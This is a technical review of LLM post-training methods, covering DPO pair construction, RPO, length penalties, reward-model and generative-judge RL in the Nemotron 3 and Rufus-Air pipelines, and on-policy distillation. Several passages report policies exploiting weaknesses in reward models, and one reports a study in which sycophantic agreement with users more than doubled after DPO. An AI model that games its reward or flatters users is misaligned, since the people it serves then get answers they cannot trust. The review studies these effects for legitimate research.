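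NVIDIA and the Allen Institute used the same steps of generating, scoring and selecting responses to make pairs for DPO. In Tülu 3, four models from a pool answer each prompt. The response with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response becomes the rejected one. If the four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores averages 2, compared with 3 if the lowest-rated response were always rejected.

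### Which responses and prompts made better pairs

Lambert and colleagues tested several choices about the pairs separately. In one experiment, they compared three datasets with the same prompts. In the first, both responses in every pair came from models other than the SFT model that DPO would train. In the second, one response in every pair came from that SFT model. The third mixed the two kinds of pair. Including the SFT model's responses raised the average benchmark score compared with the first dataset.

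This is direct evidence for on-policy data, but only for pairs in which one response is on-policy. The SFT model was also weaker than some of the models in the pool, so replacing one of their responses with its own probably also changed the quality gap within pairs. In the final mixture, the set that the team labels on-policy has 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the total for the 8B model.

Adding new prompts helped more than adding pairs for the same prompts. The team took UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and formed extra pairs from the existing responses, for a total of 383,000. The average score hardly changed, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. As with InstructGPT's rankings, pairs from the same prompt carry overlapping information. Adding pairs with new prompts raised scores, and prompts that the model had not seen in SFT worked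 slightly better than reused ones.

The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback helps the larger model less because weaker models wrote most of its responses. They also generated new responses and labels for the prompts in three existing datasets. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals, although both the responses and the judge had changed.

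NVIDIA's repeated rounds of data generation and tuning are harder to interpret. NVIDIA first used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral, to generate data for tuning an early checkpoint of its own model. The tuned checkpoint was better than Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the data for the next round. NVIDIA concludes that a model can surpass the one that generated its training data. But pretraining was still under way, so each round also started from a stronger base model, and the rounds alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better data.

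NVIDIA inferred that its synthetic prompts were easier than real users' prompts, because the reward model rated Mixtral's answers to the synthetic ones as more helpful. It therefore combined the two kinds, and kept the prompts for SFT separate from those for preference tuning.

### Changes to the DPO loss

All three developers with 2024 reports altered DPO. NVIDIA found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, even when the chosen ones were good. Long training also improved some benchmark scores while lowering others. Meta and NVIDIA each added an SFT loss on the chosen response. This loss rises as the chosen response becomes less likely, so minimising it counteracts the fall in probability. Meta gave the loss a weight of 0.2, while NVIDIA searched for a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001.

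Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the loss, including the token that ends a response. Since this token appears in both the preferred and the rejected response, DPO trains the model to make it more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and attributed this to the conflict. Neither developer gives figures for a model trained without these changes.

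For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues divided each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, |y|:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − (β/|y_r|) · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ).

If training makes every token of a response 1% more likely, the log-ratio grows by about 1 for a 100-token response and about 4 for a 400-token one. The same change per token therefore counts four times as much in the longer response under ordinary DPO, but equally in both once the log-ratio is divided by length. The team expected dividing by length to reduce the preference for long answers that both people and model judges tend to show. It also changes the scale of β, so their setting of 5 is not comparable with Meta's 0.1.

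NVIDIA's change, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), goes further, because it uses the size of the gap between two reward-model scores, which DPO ignores. If DPO training continues for long enough, it can make the model unlearn good responses that happened to lose. RPO instead tries to make the policy's implicit reward gap, a, match the reward model's gap, b. In the version NVIDIA used, the loss is

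σ(b) · log( σ(b) / σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) · log( (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) ).

Differentiating gives the chosen response a coefficient of β · (σ(b) − σ(a)), and the rejected response the same coefficient with a minus sign. At the start of a round, a is zero, so σ(a) is 0.5. The coefficient is about 0.45β for A and D, whose scores differ by 3, and about 0.23β for A and B, whose scores differ by 1. DPO, the limiting case in which b is infinitely large, would give 0.5β for both pairs. RPO stops pushing the two responses apart once a reaches b, and pushes them back together if a exceeds b. Using the size of the score gap helps only if the reward model gets it roughly right.

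NVIDIA measured the model after each stage. In the table, MT-Bench uses a GPT-4 model to judge conversations, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions such as writing a required number of paragraphs.

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
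| RPO, first round | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, second round | 8.31 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, third round | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO hardly changed the scores, and the first round of RPO raised all of them. The new loss may not explain the gain, because the data changed at the same time. The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs and the RPO stage 300,000, with a looser filter on the chosen responses. RPO also started from the DPO model, used it as the new reference model, and put less weight on the SFT term. To isolate the effect of the loss, NVIDIA would have had to run another round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs. HumanEval fell in the second round of RPO, and MT-Bench fell in the third.

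### Reasons for choosing DPO over PPO

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta briefly explains why it chose DPO over PPO. It describes more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. It also reports that, in its own tests, DPO needed less compute for large models than methods such as PPO and performed better, especially on IFEval. Meta published no scores, settings or compute figures for that comparison, so other researchers can't judge how well it tuned PPO, and the result is weak evidence about the two methods in general.

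Lambert and colleagues did publish numbers. They began with an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 on their benchmarks and trained it on UltraFeedback with different optimisers:

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, a DPO variant | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO produced both the best and the worst scores. Its scores varied by 10.5 points across settings, while its best was only 1.8 points above PPO's. With the same learning rate and β, three passes over the data gave 53.4 and one pass gave 57.3. The team tried six settings for this method and two for PPO, so some of its lead may come from the greater number of attempts. The team ran ordinary DPO once, with three passes.

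A later experiment compared DPO and PPO more evenly. The researchers took one DPO mixture, trained a reward model on its comparisons and ran PPO on its prompts with several values of β. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's but slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. But the team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and says that more tuning or compute could well have improved PPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DPO is more economical, as the team concludes, than that it trains better models.

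Because DPO is fast and takes little compute, the developers also used its length-normalised form to test prompts, responses and judges while developing the data. The data they selected this way suits DPO, and a team that had used PPO throughout might have settled on a different mixture.

### Verifiable rewards after DPO

Lambert and colleagues used PPO with verifiable rewards for the last stage of Tülu 3. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, minus the usual KL penalty. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and from instructions with constraints that a program could check.

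For the 8B model, the average over 12 benchmarks rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after the last stage. For the 70B model, it rose from 72.6 to 76.2 after DPO and did not change after the last stage. DPO therefore contributed most of the improvement over SFT. About 43% of the 8B model's rise after DPO came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, on which its score went from 12.4 to 33.5. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4o had labelled the training pairs, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with a model closely related to the labeller. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO.

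Verifiable rewards had narrower effects, raising the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. The score also rose from 33.0 to 35.4 on a mathematics benchmark that the team had kept out of development, so the gain extended beyond the tests used in development. Instruction-following transferred less well, as the final model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on a new test with different constraints. The 405B model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after the team trained it on MATH problems alone.

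The researchers also ran the last stage, PPO, from both an SFT model and a DPO model. Both could reach the same reward on GSM8K's training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point to get there. The stronger starting model usually did better on test problems. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made results noisier. Even without a learned reward, weak KL penalties usually led to lower average scores across the benchmarks, so verifiable rewards do not remove the risk of overoptimisation.

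Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied these practices to the Allen Institute's own base models and extended the stage with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 follows the same order of stages, with more varied tasks in the last one.

### Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct

The institute tuned two main versions of Olmo 3, each in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The institute trained both with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but on different data.

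For Think, SFT uses synthetic examples with long reasoning, and reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, including some prompts whose answers a program cannot check. For Instruct, the SFT data includes examples of calling external software functions. Its DPO data adds multi-turn conversations and adjusts response lengths to encourage concise answers. Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning then improved the model without undoing the brevity it had learned from DPO. A preference pair can teach brevity directly by ranking a short good answer above a long one, whereas a check of the final answer rewards long and short correct responses equally.

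The comparisons for both versions draw on delta learning, which treats the difference between the two responses as more important than the quality of either. Reportedly, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter model. No judge has to compare the texts, because the larger model's response is always labelled as the better one. Some labels will be wrong, but this should be uncommon because the models differ so much in ability.

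The developers also reportedly found that more SFT on the strong model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. SFT makes everything in the strong response more likely, including habits of style that may be no better than Olmo 3's own. In DPO, much of what the two responses have in common cancels out. If both set out a solution in the same way but only the strong response checks the arithmetic, DPO mostly trains the model to check. A model that has already learned what it can by imitation could still benefit from that contrast.

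Neither response in such a pair comes from the policy, whereas adding the policy's own responses had helped in Tülu 3. The findings are compatible because the Tülu 3 experiment used a judge's labels and did not set out to create a large gap in ability. Olmo 3 Think gets on-policy data later, when it samples its own responses during reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues say that the DPO stage improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

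The team reports gains for Think after every stage. It selected each stage's result from several runs with different learning rates and other settings. Tuning the 32B model took about nine of the 56 days between the start of pretraining and the final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

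## Developers' reports since 2025: reinforcement learning against reward models and judges

The 2024 pipelines mostly used DPO to train on preferences and used reinforcement learning only for answers that a program could check. Several developers have since returned to reinforcement learning for preferences as well. The policy generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model or a judging language model scores them. These pipelines also train on verifiable rewards, so their developers have to decide when to introduce the model-based rewards, which are less reliable.

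*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model. NVIDIA's reports *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cover three models of one family. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Rufus-Air uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters, and Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

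| Pipeline | Data for the preference stage | Source of the reward | Place of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | HelpSteer3, user votes from LMArena, synthetic safety data | Generative reward model, 235B | Between two stages with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Super | HelpSteer3, LMArena votes, newer human comparisons | Generative reward model, 235B, guided by written principles | Alongside verifiable rewards, then alone near the end |
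| Nemotron 3 Ultra | A larger set, with additions aimed at weaknesses found between rounds | Generative reward model built from Ultra itself | In a separate chat model, later distilled into Ultra |
| Rufus-Air | 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF | Open Bradley–Terry reward model, 8B | Last of eight stages |

### Rufus-Air's public data

Rufus-Air's SFT mixture has 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets. The Amazon team bought no new human annotation and generated none of the responses itself. Other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, had written many of the responses, so the recipe still depends indirectly on stronger models.

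Mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of the samples in this mixture but 49.1% of the tokens that count towards the loss, because they contain long reasoning or many steps of tool use.

SFT ran for about 13 days on 512 GPUs and used more compute than any other stage the team could account for. Scores on held-out tests stopped improving within the first of three passes over the data, although the training loss kept falling. The team therefore continued from a checkpoint at step 3,799 of about 7,100. That checkpoint already beat the official tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air by 24 points on IFBench, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, but trailed it by 6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The official version had been through reinforcement learning, so the SFT data alone could substitute for much of that training on some tasks.

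The team then ran six stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of agent (general tool use, software engineering and web search). A group of responses to the same prompt gives no training signal if all of them earn the same reward, so the team began most of these stages by removing prompts that the policy already solved more than about 80% of the time. In the reasoning stage it also filtered during training, drawing 16 responses for each of 1,024 prompts and keeping only groups with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. It needed 256 such groups for each batch, so it could discard up to three quarters of the responses.

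### Why preference training comes last

Chang and colleagues order the stages by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. The reasoning and coding stages run first because a checker or unit tests give a reward of 1 or 0. RLHF, by which they mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, comes last. Instruction-following is an exception because it runs early even though a language model judges part of it. The team explains that the SFT model already follows instructions fairly well, which leaves the policy little room to exploit the judge. They saw no serious exploitation in that stage.

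Putting RLHF last ensures that no later stage builds on a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, but it also leaves no later stage to correct that policy. The final updates could also damage skills learned earlier, because every stage changes the same parameters. The stated benefit of this order is that training spends less time optimising an exploitable reward, which isn't quite right if the stage would run for the same number of updates anywhere in the sequence.

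For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA put a stage of verifiable rewards both before and after RLHF. For Super, it used the preference reward throughout the main stage and again in a later stage devoted to that reward. None of these reports compares two stage orders on the same data. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped their order, and that they have not shown it to be optimal.

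Later training on verifiable rewards may do little to reduce sycophancy learned during preference tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows Olmo 3 7B through its tuning. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later training on verifiable rewards. A reward based only on whether an answer is correct does little to discourage flattery in conversations where nothing is checked.

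### The prompts that the reward model could score

For RLHF, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open Bradley–Terry reward model. The team chose reinforcement learning over DPO to train the policy on its own responses, scored by the reward model, rather than on a fixed set of preference pairs, but did not run DPO for comparison.

This approach needs only prompts. The team considered three public preference datasets as sources, and it reports three choices that failed:

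- Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected for Bai and colleagues' assistant, noticeably harmed other skills, especially coding and instruction-following.
- With prompts from HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA set with more varied and complex requests, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.
- Instruction-following and agent prompts did not suit the stage, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met complicated constraints.

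The HelpSteer3 failure is the most informative because it shows that a reward model can look accurate on an existing set of pairs and still be unreliable during training, when it has to rank about 16 attempts by one strong model instead of two responses that may differ obviously. The reward model gave the dataset's chosen responses an average score of 9.60 and its rejected responses 2.95, a wider gap than on either of the other two datasets. But it struggled to score the policy's new responses to the same prompts consistently.

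The final run used HH-RLHF after all, but with a filter that removed every example whose recorded responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which cut the dataset from 112,052 examples to 75,815. The filter is slightly odd, because training never used the recorded responses. Presumably a conversation with a broken response often has a faulty prompt too.

Training also did not use the human labels. Human preferences influenced Rufus-Air's RLHF stage only through whatever data the Skywork model had been trained on, and Anthropic's crowdworkers contributed mainly the opening of each conversation. These openings were the simplest prompts of the three sets, with recorded responses averaging under 80 tokens. The team chose prompts that an 8-billion-parameter reward model could judge, so the stage probably gave the 106-billion-parameter policy little direct practice on the harder requests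 it can handle.

### Rufus-Air's length penalty and results

The team used GRPO to optimise the reward model's score, with a penalty on long responses because answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful. The penalty lowers a long response's score only if that score is positive.

This makes the zero point of the reward scale matter, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix one. Suppose four long responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The penalty can lower only the first two. If the reward model had added 10 to every score, GRPO without the penalty would compute the same advantages, but the penalty could now lower all four scores. How strongly the stage discourages length on a given prompt therefore depends partly on where the reward model's training happened to put zero.

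Chang and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on Arena-Hard v2, in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. RLHF raised the win rate from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing. The two gains are close on the Bradley–Terry scale, at about 0.51 and 0.58. The creative writing gain is more than twice as large in percentage points because the win rate on hard prompts was already high and had less room to rise. The other benchmarks monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

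The stage clearly changed how another model judged the answers, with little loss elsewhere. It is unknown whether people would judge them the same way. The stage was also meant to produce harmless responses, but none of the team's benchmarks measures harmlessness.

Even after the gain, Rufus-Air scored lower on creative writing than the official GLM-4.5-Air (60.3%) and Nemotron 3 Super (61.5%). The team reports no Arena-Hard scores for checkpoints earlier than the one just before RLHF, so the low starting score of 38.56% could come from the SFT data or from six stages of training on other things. If the latter, RLHF may have partly restored a skill that those stages had weakened.

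### Training a reward model to write out its judgement

NVIDIA's pipelines use a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and then scores them. For Nano, NVIDIA trained the reward model from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. It rates the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

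NVIDIA trained this judge with GRPO as well, drawing eight judgements for each pair. Each judgement earned the reward

R = −10 · F − |P_1 − G_1| − |P_2 − G_2| − |P_rank − G_rank|,

where P is a predicted score, G is the corresponding label in the dataset, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels for a pair are 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. A judgement of 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3 is off by one in two places and earns −2. The written assessment earns nothing directly. Training favours whatever reasoning tends to end in the right numbers, much as a mathematics reward favours reasoning that ends in the right answer.

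Each pair appeared in both orders, to keep the judge from favouring whichever response came first.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several earlier works for the claim that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and are harder to exploit. NVIDIA's own evidence is that the judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test set rose during training. This is good evidence that the judge improved, but NVIDIA published no comparison showing how much better a policy becomes with this judge than with an ordinary reward model. The judge also uses a lot of compute because it writes a chain of reasoning for every comparison.

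### Comparing 16 responses in a circle

Group-based methods need one reward per response, but this judge scores responses in pairs. Nano's policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 judgements. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with the next, which takes 16. With 128 prompts per batch, this reduces the judgements per update from 15,360 to 2,048. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its reward is the average of its two scores.

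With four responses, the judge compares A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. If A scores 4 against B and 5 against D, its reward is the average, 4.5. If B and C both score 3 in their comparison, the ranking breaks the tie. A ranking of 3, which slightly favours B, adds 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 to B's score and subtracts 0.5 from C's. If B also scored 3 against A, its reward is the average of 3.5 and 3, which is 3.25.

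The drawback of this saving is that a response's reward may depend partly on which others are judged alongside it, because the judge may mark it down when it appears beside an excellent one. Scores on a fixed scale from 1 to 5 should limit this, to the extent that the judge applies the scale consistently.

Nano's responses soon became much longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The judge's input did not include that reasoning, so NVIDIA distinguishes the growth in length from exploitation of the reward model. Longer reasoning seems to have produced slightly better answers, but the improvement is rarely worth the extra length for ordinary chat prompts.

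NVIDIA's remedy compares lengths within each group of responses. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their length. NVIDIA then subtracts the group's average weight from each weight and adds half of the result to the reward. For reasoning lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the adjustments are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. Answer lengths are weighted separately in the same way. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer can each receive a further 0.5, but only if their quality scores are near the top of the group.

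According to NVIDIA, verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. The adjustments are relative to other responses to the same problem, so responses to a hard problem are not penalised just because it needs long answers. But the rule uses only each response's position between the shortest and the longest, so four responses of nearly equal length would get adjustments as large as four of very different lengths. GRPO has the same weakness because it divides by the standard deviation.

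Developers have since tried other rules for penalising length. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run on tasks with constraints. The run penalises length only in responses that score at or below their group's average. These responses start to lose reward after 32,768 tokens and lose at most 0.25. Responses that score above the average have no length penalty until late in the run, when a small length term applies to the whole group.

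### Preference rewards alongside verifiable ones in Super

For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained its judge to follow written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the model on matters such as safety and how it describes itself. Throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage, the model trained on the judge's rewards alongside mathematics, coding, tool use and other tasks, in 21 environments in total. After a separate software-engineering stage, NVIDIA ran another stage using only the judge's preference reward.

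The mixed stage has a practical justification, since NVIDIA found that training on all environments together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single one led to severe losses on other benchmarks. A final stage that uses only the preference reward seems to run the same risk. Rufus-Air had only small losses in such a stage, but its developers had first discarded several sets of prompts that harmed performance. Super's evaluation table covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show how the last stage changed the scores.

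Super's responses were also not strictly on-policy. One set of machines generated responses continuously while another trained the policy, and NVIDIA sent the generating machines new parameters as soon as they were ready. A single response could therefore start under one version of the policy and finish under the next. NVIDIA let the generating machines fall at most one update behind and ignored tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the two versions. The gap between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained was far smaller than with a fixed DPO dataset.

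### Ultra's chat teacher

NVIDIA saw its policies exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often as they grew, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that write out their reasoning reduced the problem, but many failures remained. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company therefore built a judge from Ultra's SFT checkpoint and trained it on more data. Meta had started Llama 2's reward models from chat checkpoints for a related reason.

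NVIDIA used this judge to train a separate copy of Ultra, the chat teacher, through several rounds of RLHF, rather than applying it to Ultra itself in a final stage. After each round, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and gathered data aimed at its weaknesses. Because the judge follows written principles, the team could change what the judge rewarded between rounds without retraining it. This is a form of iterated collection that renews the prompts and principles but can keep the same judge. Without fresh human comparisons, though, the judge may become less reliable as the policy changes.

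More than ten specialised models served as teachers, including ones for software engineering, search, office work and safety. NVIDIA says it separated them because, with so many environments in one mixture, each contributes only a few samples to a batch and its signal gets diluted.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In the ordinary version, the teacher writes responses and the student is trained on them with SFT, as Llama 2's smaller models were on the 70B model's selected answers. The student then trains only on text that the teacher would write, so its training doesn't cover the situations it reaches after making its own mistakes.

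On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the response, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have made each token. The token y_t then gets the coefficient

log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the coefficient is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the coefficient is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. A 1,000-token response gets 1,000 of these coefficients from the teacher, compared with a single score from a reward model.

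On average this minimises KL( π ‖ π_teacher ). It amounts to the standard RLHF objective with the reward removed and the teacher in place of the reference model. The KL penalty, which normally limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, becomes the only training signal and moves the policy towards the teacher.

NVIDIA first trained the student with SFT and verifiable rewards. The student then answered prompts from every domain, and the teacher for that domain scored each answer. Each batch had 1,024 prompts with one response each, and sampling more responses per prompt did not help. That makes sense, because the teacher supplies the coefficients, so responses need not be compared within a group. NVIDIA ran the procedure twice. For the second pass, it trained several new teachers, including a second chat teacher, from the model produced by the first.

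The table shows how far the student moved towards its teachers. GDPval contains professional office tasks, BrowseComp tests hard web searches, Terminal Bench tests work on a command line, and HLE is a set of expert questions answered without tools.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after both passes | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
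| GDPval | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| IFBench | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student scored higher than its teacher on Terminal Bench, possibly because it had also learned from the office-work teacher. Its HLE score barely changed. NVIDIA attributes this to the reasoning teacher's extra SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. A teacher only scores what the student writes, so it cannot reward a better line of reasoning that the student never attempts.

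A short round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation raised the final GDPval score from 35.3 to 46.7 and BrowseComp from 33.0 to 44.4, but HLE only from 26.3 to 26.7. NVIDIA's interpretation is that the student learned to write responses that the teachers can judge well. The published figures don't include the student's scores straight after that SFT, so some of the improvement may have come from imitation alone.

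None of the 11 benchmarks in NVIDIA's distillation results uses a judge to compare everyday chat answers, although GDPval does depend on how an evaluator judges open-ended work such as reports and spreadsheets. The results therefore don't show how much of the chat teacher's RLHF training carried over to the student. Distillation does have an advantage when a reward is easy to exploit, because only the teacher trains against the judge and developers can inspect the teacher before distilling it into the student. If they miss an exploit, the student will learn it too.

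### DPO and distillation in two smaller models

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses similar components in a different order. Training starts with SFT, continues with on-policy distillation from a teacher, and ends with reinforcement learning against a combination of reward models, automatic checks and measures of task success, with RLHF as one of the goals. Distillation here prepares the model for preference training, whereas in Ultra it transfers the results of that training.

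DPO also remains in use. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a model with about a billion parameters, describes distillation from a teacher followed by one pass of ordinary offline DPO, with the length normalisation used in Tülu 3. The developers later used reinforcement learning, alternating it with further SFT. The reinforcement learning eventually became unstable, which they link to their high learning rate and heavily off-policy data.

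### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models mainly cover capabilities, risks and safety tests. Chang and colleagues write that accounts of post-training often resemble a system card more than a recipe, and leave out most of what another team would need.

Developers who report only that a model went through "reinforcement learning" or "human feedback" leave out the details needed to compare data, exploration and optimiser. These include how many comparisons they used, which models wrote the responses, whether people or models judged them, and which optimiser they then used. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's paper by Bai and colleagues covered much of this in 2022.

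The public evidence therefore does not show that frontier developers have abandoned PPO for GRPO, or DPO for reinforcement learning. The open reports are also an unrepresentative sample. Rufus-Air learned from the outputs of DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, and Ultra's chat data began with responses from GLM-5. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to learn from, and may have to rely more on human labels, verifiable rewards or its own model's samples.

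## Controlled experiments on fixed training data

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) notes that much of the research on preference tuning concentrates on the optimiser and treats data construction only implicitly. A few groups have instead kept DPO as the optimiser and changed only the preference pairs, which they fixed before training. Two of these studies, both from 2025, start from the same model and seem to disagree about what makes a good pair.

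### Chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on response pairs whose quality they varied. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. For each prompt, a 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted five responses into tiers from best to worst. In some runs they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one, and in others they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, each averaged over three runs.

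| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.5 on the average, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9 and 2.3. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response matters relatively little. This fits the AlpacaEval results better than the average, where changing the rejected response had about half the effect of changing the chosen one. Their Open Assistant results support the conclusion more clearly, since improving the chosen response added 3.1 points to the average and worsening the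 rejected one added 0.5. DPO on pairs with a low-quality chosen response also left that average a point below the untuned model's.

These runs confound the gap with the quality of the chosen response, because the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and improving only the chosen response widens it. Pan and colleagues built further datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two. Two of these datasets had nearly the same gap, about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, but average chosen scores of −2.98 and −5.15. The resulting models scored 33.0 and 24.3 on AlpacaEval. Another dataset kept the higher-scoring chosen responses but narrowed the gap to 1.92, which lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 33.0 to 31.6. AlpacaEval scores thus rose by about 4.0 points per reward point of chosen quality and about 0.9 per reward point of gap. In a second set of comparisons,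 the figures were 2.3 and 0.3. With the gap fixed, better chosen responses come with better rejected ones, so even this design can't vary chosen quality alone.

Much of the AlpacaEval gain may come from imitating good responses. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. On IFEval, though, SFT scored 74.1 and DPO 77.4, so the contrast with rejected responses did help there.

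### Pairs from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than the model's own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Olmo 3's developers used this idea to build their DPO pairs.

The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings per response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the count to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on both sides gave 6.1. The model had learned from the unequal pairs to write more or fewer headings, but nothing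 in the data indicated where to stop.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and the 271,000 prompts from its DPO stage. They replaced the responses with those of two small models from the same family and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen.

| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Tuned model's average, 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
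| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
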